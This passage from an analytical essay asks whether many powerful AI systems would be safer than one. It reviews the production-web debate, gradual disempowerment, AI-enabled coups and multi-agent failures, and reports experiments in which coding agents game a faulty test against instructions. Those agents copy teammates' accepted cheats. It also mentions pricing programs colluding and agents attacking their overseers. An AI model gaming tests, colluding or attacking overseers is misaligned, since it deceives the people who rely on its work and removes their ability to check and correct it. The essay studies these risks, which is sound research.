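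Pachocki released his figures in the hope that companies would agree on common limits. Each company would stop at a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. While the leaders waited, followers could catch up. However, according to Lorica's summary, Anthropic worries that companies might use the pause to get more out of reinforcement learning or find better training methods, which could open a hidden gap. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing also gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. This is a drawback in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, because an AI that knows it is ahead is more likely to attack.

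### The multiplicity thesis against the record

Critch and Krueger expected that success with one powerful AI would soon create pressure to share it, copy it or both. There have been signs of all four of their pathways since 2020, though some developed differently from how the thesis describes.

Outsiders have sought control over companies' AI systems. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk while its Claude model was supporting American operations in Iran. The government wanted a say in what the AI would do but did not become a joint owner, so the dispute is evidence that outsiders have an incentive to seek control, not that they shared it.

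Creators have also fallen out, which could have left several stakeholders sharing one AI but instead produced more developers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Musk, one of OpenAI's first co-chairs, founded the competitor xAI.

Sales have spread AI widely, but the thesis leaves out that most customers of the leading companies rent access and never hold a copy. These customers can give the AI orders, but they remain stakeholders only while the company agrees to serve them. Segal warns that companies could cut off weaker states in a dispute over taxes or regulation. Someone who has downloaded Kimi or Ergo doesn't depend on its maker in this way.

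Replication has the strongest support. Several companies have reached similar scores within months of each other, and developers who give their models away reach them a few months later. Kimi and Ergo come from different countries, so one government could not easily have prevented both.

This evidence fits the thesis well, but it is a weak test of the most important case. Critch and Krueger were describing what happens once someone can delegate effectively to a powerful AI, and they did not say what they meant by "soon". If a copy three months later counts, the thesis has held up. But in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, an attack takes only days. An AI that could attack that quickly could disable its imitators long before they finished copying it, even if the incentives to copy it were as strong as Critch and Krueger expected.

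### A close race and a later lead

Today's rivalry between AI developers gives some information about how far they lag behind one another, but much less about the balance between attack and defence, because no AI has yet tried to eliminate its competitors. If the leading AI could do that in three days, even a one-week lead would be enough.

Millidge noticed that people favoured the one-AI view when OpenAI was years ahead, and moved towards the many-AI view once several companies were level. He pointed out that a close race is also to be expected before one AI comes to dominate. For example, someone might think the two futures equally likely, and expect a race like today's with probability 0.6 if one AI will eventually dominate and 0.9 if many will persist. Seeing the race should only modestly lower their probability that one AI will dominate, from 50% to 40%.

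Control of hardware could also turn a close race into a lopsided one. According to Segal, the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, a measure of the chips that train and run AI, and China had 15%. He thinks the countries behind may never catch up if progress keeps requiring enormous amounts of computing power and AI begins to improve itself. These figures are for countries, so they don't show how evenly the American share is divided among companies. But the leading American companies are subject to one government, and if it took them over, several developers would come under one controller without any company winning the race.

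A company able to disable every other laboratory would still face states with nuclear weapons. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power before that state noticed and responded, partly because states can disconnect their command systems from outside networks. According to the paper, a takeoff lasting months or years would probably give China time to react, though a large and unexpected breakthrough might not. This makes a decisive strategic advantage harder to obtain than victory in the lag-attack-defence model, where the leader only has to defeat another AI.

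## Whether multiplicity is dangerous when each system serves its user

If powerful AIs pursue goals of their own, people are in danger however many AIs there are. It is less clear whether people would be in danger if every AI did what its own user wanted. Christiano's 2019 story doesn't settle this, because the systems in it fail their users. In 2021 Critch published stories about many AI systems destroying humanity together, and Christiano argued with him about whether this could happen while the systems still served their owners.

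### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, told several stories of human extinction in which no single person, company or AI is the cause. The longest develops the machine economy from his report with Krueger, and he called it the production web:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning. Competing companies turn it into management assistants, which study a firm's cash flow and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work.
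2. Companies that don't automate fall behind, so companies in nearly every industry do.
3. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and they increasingly trade with each other until, as in the 2020 report, they need nothing from anyone else.
4. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap.
5. Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, which leave regulators little to audit. Courts see consumers doing well and find no harm. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content.
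6. People finally realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival. By then they depend on the companies too much to stop them, and the factories are too well defended. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate and keep up. Some countries then attract the new companies with loose rules and grow rich, while stricter countries relax their own rules or lose importance. In the fastest version, which ends in extinction like all the others, organisations run entirely by software take over much of the economy in about a year.

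Critch called this kind of pattern a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it tends to continue after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't depend on who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one member, she will catch up with the others, and it makes little difference who walks in front. To keep one person away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere. Similarly, shutting down one automated company may achieve little if a competitor takes over its customers.

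Such processes can also be useful, for example when firms compete to find better ways to regulate AI. To counter the harmful ones, Critch recommended giving individual AI systems a strong preference for human survival and also reducing the pressure to compete. One reader who greatly admired the post thought the companies it described were too efficient, since large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers may refuse to deal with a company that has no human staff.

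### What a loyal chief executive would do

Christiano replied in the comments that the machines in this story were already failing their owners. Suppose Maria owns shares in a cement company with an AI chief executive. She wants both money and breathable air. If factories were using up the oxygen, an AI aligned with her would tell her, and would work as hard to secure air for her as it did to secure limestone for the company. Christiano asked why such an AI wouldn't explain to the board what was happening, and how the company's wealth stopped reaching its shareholders if every machine involved was trying to benefit them. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, had already objected that the assistants in the story were not aligned with their users.

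Critch answered that the boards would give up control themselves. Suppose a board meets its AI chief executive every week to check that the company is still doing what the board wants. A rival drops these meetings and starts closing deals within hours. The board then tells its own AI to skip the meetings too. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway.

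The boards face a prisoner's dilemma. In an invented example, two boards each earn 3 if both keep the meetings and 2 if both drop them. If only one drops them, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Each board earns more by dropping the meetings whatever the other does, but if both drop them, both earn less than if they had kept them. Critch thought real boards would want everyone to stop but would fail to reach an agreement. Competition law might even prevent them from trying.

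Critch also treated alignment as a matter of degree. If each decision preserves 99.9% of what a board cares about, a thousand uncorrected decisions preserve only about 37%. An AI that seems almost perfectly loyal day to day could therefore lead a company far from what its owners wanted.

Christiano did not accept that this AI was loyal. He called it "a paradigm example of being misaligned" to keep an owner happy with each decision while drifting away from what the owner really wants. A loyal AI could act quickly for a year without asking anybody and still hand over the profits when the owners wanted them.

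This is a good objection to the story as Critch told it, because he never showed how shareholders lose their claim on the company. But another commenter pointed out that companies don't always serve their shareholders. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live, or by ruining a competitor whose shares they also own. If a board tells an AI to maximise the share price, the AI can do so and still leave the owners worse off.

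### How much it costs to keep serving people

Christiano and Critch were partly arguing about the word "misaligned", but they also disagreed about how much a company loses by continuing to serve people. Christiano thought it would lose very little. If most owners reinvest 99% of their income and Maria reinvests 95%, spending the rest on herself, he estimated that her share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, her share falls by only about a third, and she ends up nearly 7,000 times as rich as when she started. On these figures, competition alone would take a very long time to push out people who wanted to spend some of their wealth on themselves.

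Critch agreed that supporting humans would be a small burden in the long run, but he feared what might happen early on. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. Inside one of them, a group starts to put business efficiency above everything else, too gradually to alarm anyone. The group's companies make that culture more productive, and the other culture copies them to keep up. In the end, the people who care only about growth dominate both cultures.

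Christiano asked why people who cared only about growth would outcompete people who cared about other things but invested just as shrewdly. Critch cited Wei Dai's idea that groups whose members all want the same thing cooperate more easily. Companies on both sides that wanted only to produce more might therefore cooperate better than the two cultures could. Christiano tested this on an American and a Chinese widget industry. An American firm that gave its methods to Chinese firms would do worse than one that sold them, so he saw no reason for competition to favour the generous firm. Critch replied that two firms might still agree to charge each other less if both gained, and that competition would favour the parts of a company that could make such deals fastest. His reply explains why automated firms might trade a lot, but not why they would sacrifice profits to raise total production.

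By the end of the exchange, Critch and Christiano agreed that better cooperation would help with almost any danger from AI. Critch also accepted another researcher's summary that his story needs both misaligned AI and a failure to coordinate, and is much less plausible if either is missing. Christiano thought that solving alignment for one owner and one AI would basically prevent the disaster. Critch thought owners would keep accepting less alignment than they could have had, in return for speed, unless somebody helped them reach an agreement.

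Critch and Christiano drew different conclusions about research. Critch expected companies to pay for alignment work anyway, so he thought an additional researcher would do more good by studying how companies and countries could strike bargains. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment yet, and that companies might be satisfied with systems that only looked aligned. Critch saw a 10% or greater chance that humanity would die out this century because competing cultures gradually gave up control of their technology. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most.

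### Honest advisers and accidental war

Shulman, who also took part in the discussion, thought governments would step in. If AI advisers were honest, they would tell the leaders of the major powers that unregulated AI companies were about to kill everyone, including the leaders. Governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries over much smaller threats. Shulman thought the major powers were few enough to reach an agreement, just as they have so far avoided nuclear war. He conceded that this might fail if AI let tiny companies or countries match the superpowers.

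Critch had also told a story in which two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to destroy the other if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. Putting people in charge of the final decision doesn't help if they have orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack.

A commenter adapted this to AI systems that sincerely try to serve their governments but are bad at strategy. Each system recommends an automatic threat because it expects the threat to prevent a war. Shulman answered that an AI powerful enough to run a country's defences should also be able to predict such a disaster and warn its leaders. The commenter thought leaders might not notice the weakness, because they would have seen the AI outperform people at many other things.

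This is the discussion's best example of loyal AI systems causing a catastrophe. Christiano defines alignment by an AI's motives, so an aligned AI can still give terrible advice. The danger should shrink as AI gets better at predicting what rivals will do, if governments wait for that improvement before giving it control of their weapons.

### One chance in ten

Other writers think people would be safer with many powerful AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one defeats the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population survives, about 10% of it will share humanity's values. With 100 independent AIs, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or more than 99.99%. People might also gain influence by joining a coalition of AIs, as small states do by allying with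 larger ones.

As with Drexler's critics, having many AIs helps only if they are independent. If every developer uses the same training method, and it has a 10% chance of working, then either all 100 AIs are aligned or none is, which is no better than having one AI. Real developers are probably between full independence and this extreme, since they don't use identical methods but do train on much of the same text and learn from each other's published research.

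Even if the AIs are completely independent, the expected share of them on humanity's side is 10% in both cases. Having many AIs replaces a 10% chance of everything with a fairly reliable tenth. That is better if people can live well on a small share of the world's resources and the other AIs leave that share alone, but worse if a single hostile AI can ruin the Earth for everybody. If each of 90 hostile AIs had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 99%.

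Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge part of this problem. They say humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long war among AIs, and that if such wars are likely enough, gambling once on a single AI might be safer. They still tentatively prefer many AIs.

Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, which funds research on decentralised technology, argued in 2025 that people had paid too little attention to the dangers of a single, centrally controlled AI project. Duettmann thought a world with many AIs might be the lesser evil and deserved more planning, but did not try to prove that it would be better or more likely.

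Duettmann suggests giving people AI representatives that look for partners, negotiate with them and read one another's code to check that each will keep its promises. The boards in Critch's story might use such representatives to agree to keep their weekly meetings. This would directly address the failure Critch feared, though companies might not want competitors to inspect their software.

Duettmann also pointed to seL4, the small core of a secure operating system. It gives each program access only to what it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one can't easily reach the rest. Engineers have proved mathematically that seL4 keeps programs apart, and autonomous systems that used it withstood a test by the American defence research agency DARPA. The example shows that dividing software into parts can contain a failure. But all the parts of such a system belong to the same owner, so it isn't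 evidence about whether several rival owners are safer than one.

### Many loyal systems under a few people

If every AI served its user perfectly, there would be no need to have many AIs in the hope that some would turn out well, and it would matter much more who the users were. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize power.

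Until now, anyone planning a coup has needed the help of many people. Suppose a plot requires 200 officers, and each independently has a 98% chance of going along with it. The chance that none refuses is about 2%. If AI systems do the officers' jobs and obey every order, the plotters avoid that risk.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe two ways a government's dependence on its soldiers and police restrains it. The government can't mistreat them too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do, and they can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Automation weakens both restraints, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it starts.

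Adding more AI systems would not help prevent a coup, since ten thousand obedient drones under one general are more dangerous than ten. More controllers able to check one another would help, as would AI systems that refuse unlawful orders. But a system that refuses such orders no longer simply serves its user, so people other than the user may be better off without perfect obedience. Giving powerful AI to more people would also make a coup harder, but it would let more people use AI recklessly, as Alexander warned OpenAI in 2015.

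### People whom no system has to serve

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence over society even if every AI system carried out its own task as instructed. Krueger, who devised the 2020 classification with Critch, co-wrote the paper.

They start with why economies and governments serve people at all. You can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want your money, and you have money because somebody needs your work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for labour has been close to 60% for more than a century. Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives people some power even where they can't vote. Culture depends on people too, because an idea that destroys all its believers usually dies out with them.

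AI could remove these reasons one at a time. If companies no longer need workers, less money reaches households, and companies have less reason to make what households want. Governments that can tax AI companies depend less on their citizens. If AI systems write most books and songs, and other AI systems increasingly choose among them, harmful ideas could spread without healthy people to pass them on. Companies and countries that limit their use of AI would fall behind those that don't.

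Kulveit and colleagues point out that one part of society may not be able to correct another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government when it no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. At first people might be richer than ever while their share of economic power shrank. Later, AI companies might outbid them for land and energy.

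This is a better answer to Christiano than the production web, because a loyal chief executive protects only the people it works for. If Maria owns no shares and nobody needs her labour, she may have no powerful AI working for her. Every AI in the economy could serve its user faithfully without doing anything for her. She could still vote, but on this argument her vote would lose much of its force once the government no longer needed her taxes or cooperation.

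Most of the support for this comes from historical comparisons. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. The comparison is useful, but the outcome is not inevitable. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, though it was one long before it found the oil. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises several accounts of this kind and notes that they assume uninterrupted AI progress and a gradual loss of human power. If progress stalled, people would have longer to write new rules, and if it jumped, a sudden takeover might come first.

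In this argument, competition among many companies and states pushes each of them to replace people. A single world government could keep people in their jobs, but it would have the advantages and dangers that Bostrom saw in any singleton. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the decline. As a first step, they suggest measuring it, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and how many major company decisions AI makes.

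### Three ways for groups of agents to fail

Hammond and colleagues cover a wider range of dangers, many far less severe than extinction. They divide failures among AI agents into three kinds, based on the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | Maria's travel and household assistants each leave it to the other to renew her insurance |
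| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Maria's and Tomas's assistants race to spend the same $900 |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate when people want them to compete | Two supermarkets' pricing programs keep the price of bread high |

All three can happen when each agent is trying to serve its user. In the supermarket example, the programs serve their owners very well, and Maria is worse off as a result. Hammond and colleagues state that aligning AI agents with different people won't prevent conflict if those people's interests differ, citing Critch and Krueger, among others.

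They also list seven conditions that make such failures more likely. Agents may hide information from each other or be unable to make promises that others believe. A small change in one part of a network may spread through the rest. Competition may favour aggressive agents, and agents that keep adapting to each other may set off a damaging feedback loop. A group may develop abilities or goals that none of its members has. Each additional agent also gives attackers another way in.

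The evidence comes from real events, earlier research and new experiments. The experiments cover failures to coordinate while driving, the spread of falsehoods and bias through networks of AI, and unprompted attacks on AI overseers. In one of the earlier studies, by Calvano and colleagues in 2020, simulated pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. This is good evidence that software can harm outsiders without being disloyal to its user. It doesn't show that such harm could grow into a catastrophe, since overcharged customers can complain to a regulator.

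Hammond and colleagues also complained that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact with one another. Such tests could be misleading if agents behave differently around other agents.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In November 2026 Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School published strong evidence that some do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six leading models, with 20,111 agents in all. Vaid wrote down the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

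Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Honest agents failed the faulty test or reported it, while cheating agents wrote code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass it.

When Vaid had agents work alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's earlier code, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Once the record included an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

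Rejecting cheats did not fully solve the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate helped if it came early enough. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record marked as accepted.

The habit could also carry over to a new problem. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

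Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. The code was unlabelled, and each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

These experiments show that an agent which usually follows instructions when alone may stop doing so after seeing what others get away with, which weakens the argument that having many agents is safer. If four agents each cheated independently 7% of the time, all four would cheat about once in 40,000 attempts. If three of them copy whatever the first gets accepted, all four could cheat nearly as often as the first does. But these agents broke an explicit instruction, so the experiments don't show what happens when every system serves its user.

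The results also depend on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most cases. Cheating may spread less easily in other kinds of work.

Vaid varied the number of AI systems in some experiments, but mainly tested the effect of seeing a cheat. Team size alone made almost no difference. When the record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and only 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. The effect of seeing a cheat didn't require a second agent. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with all 84 when the same cheat came from a teammate. Sharing work matters because it lets many agents see one agent's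 cheat.

None of the experiments varied the number of controllers, since the same experimenter set the rules for every agent. To measure the effect of having more controllers, someone would have to run the same agents first for one employer and then for several competing employers, each free to decide whether to accept a cheat.
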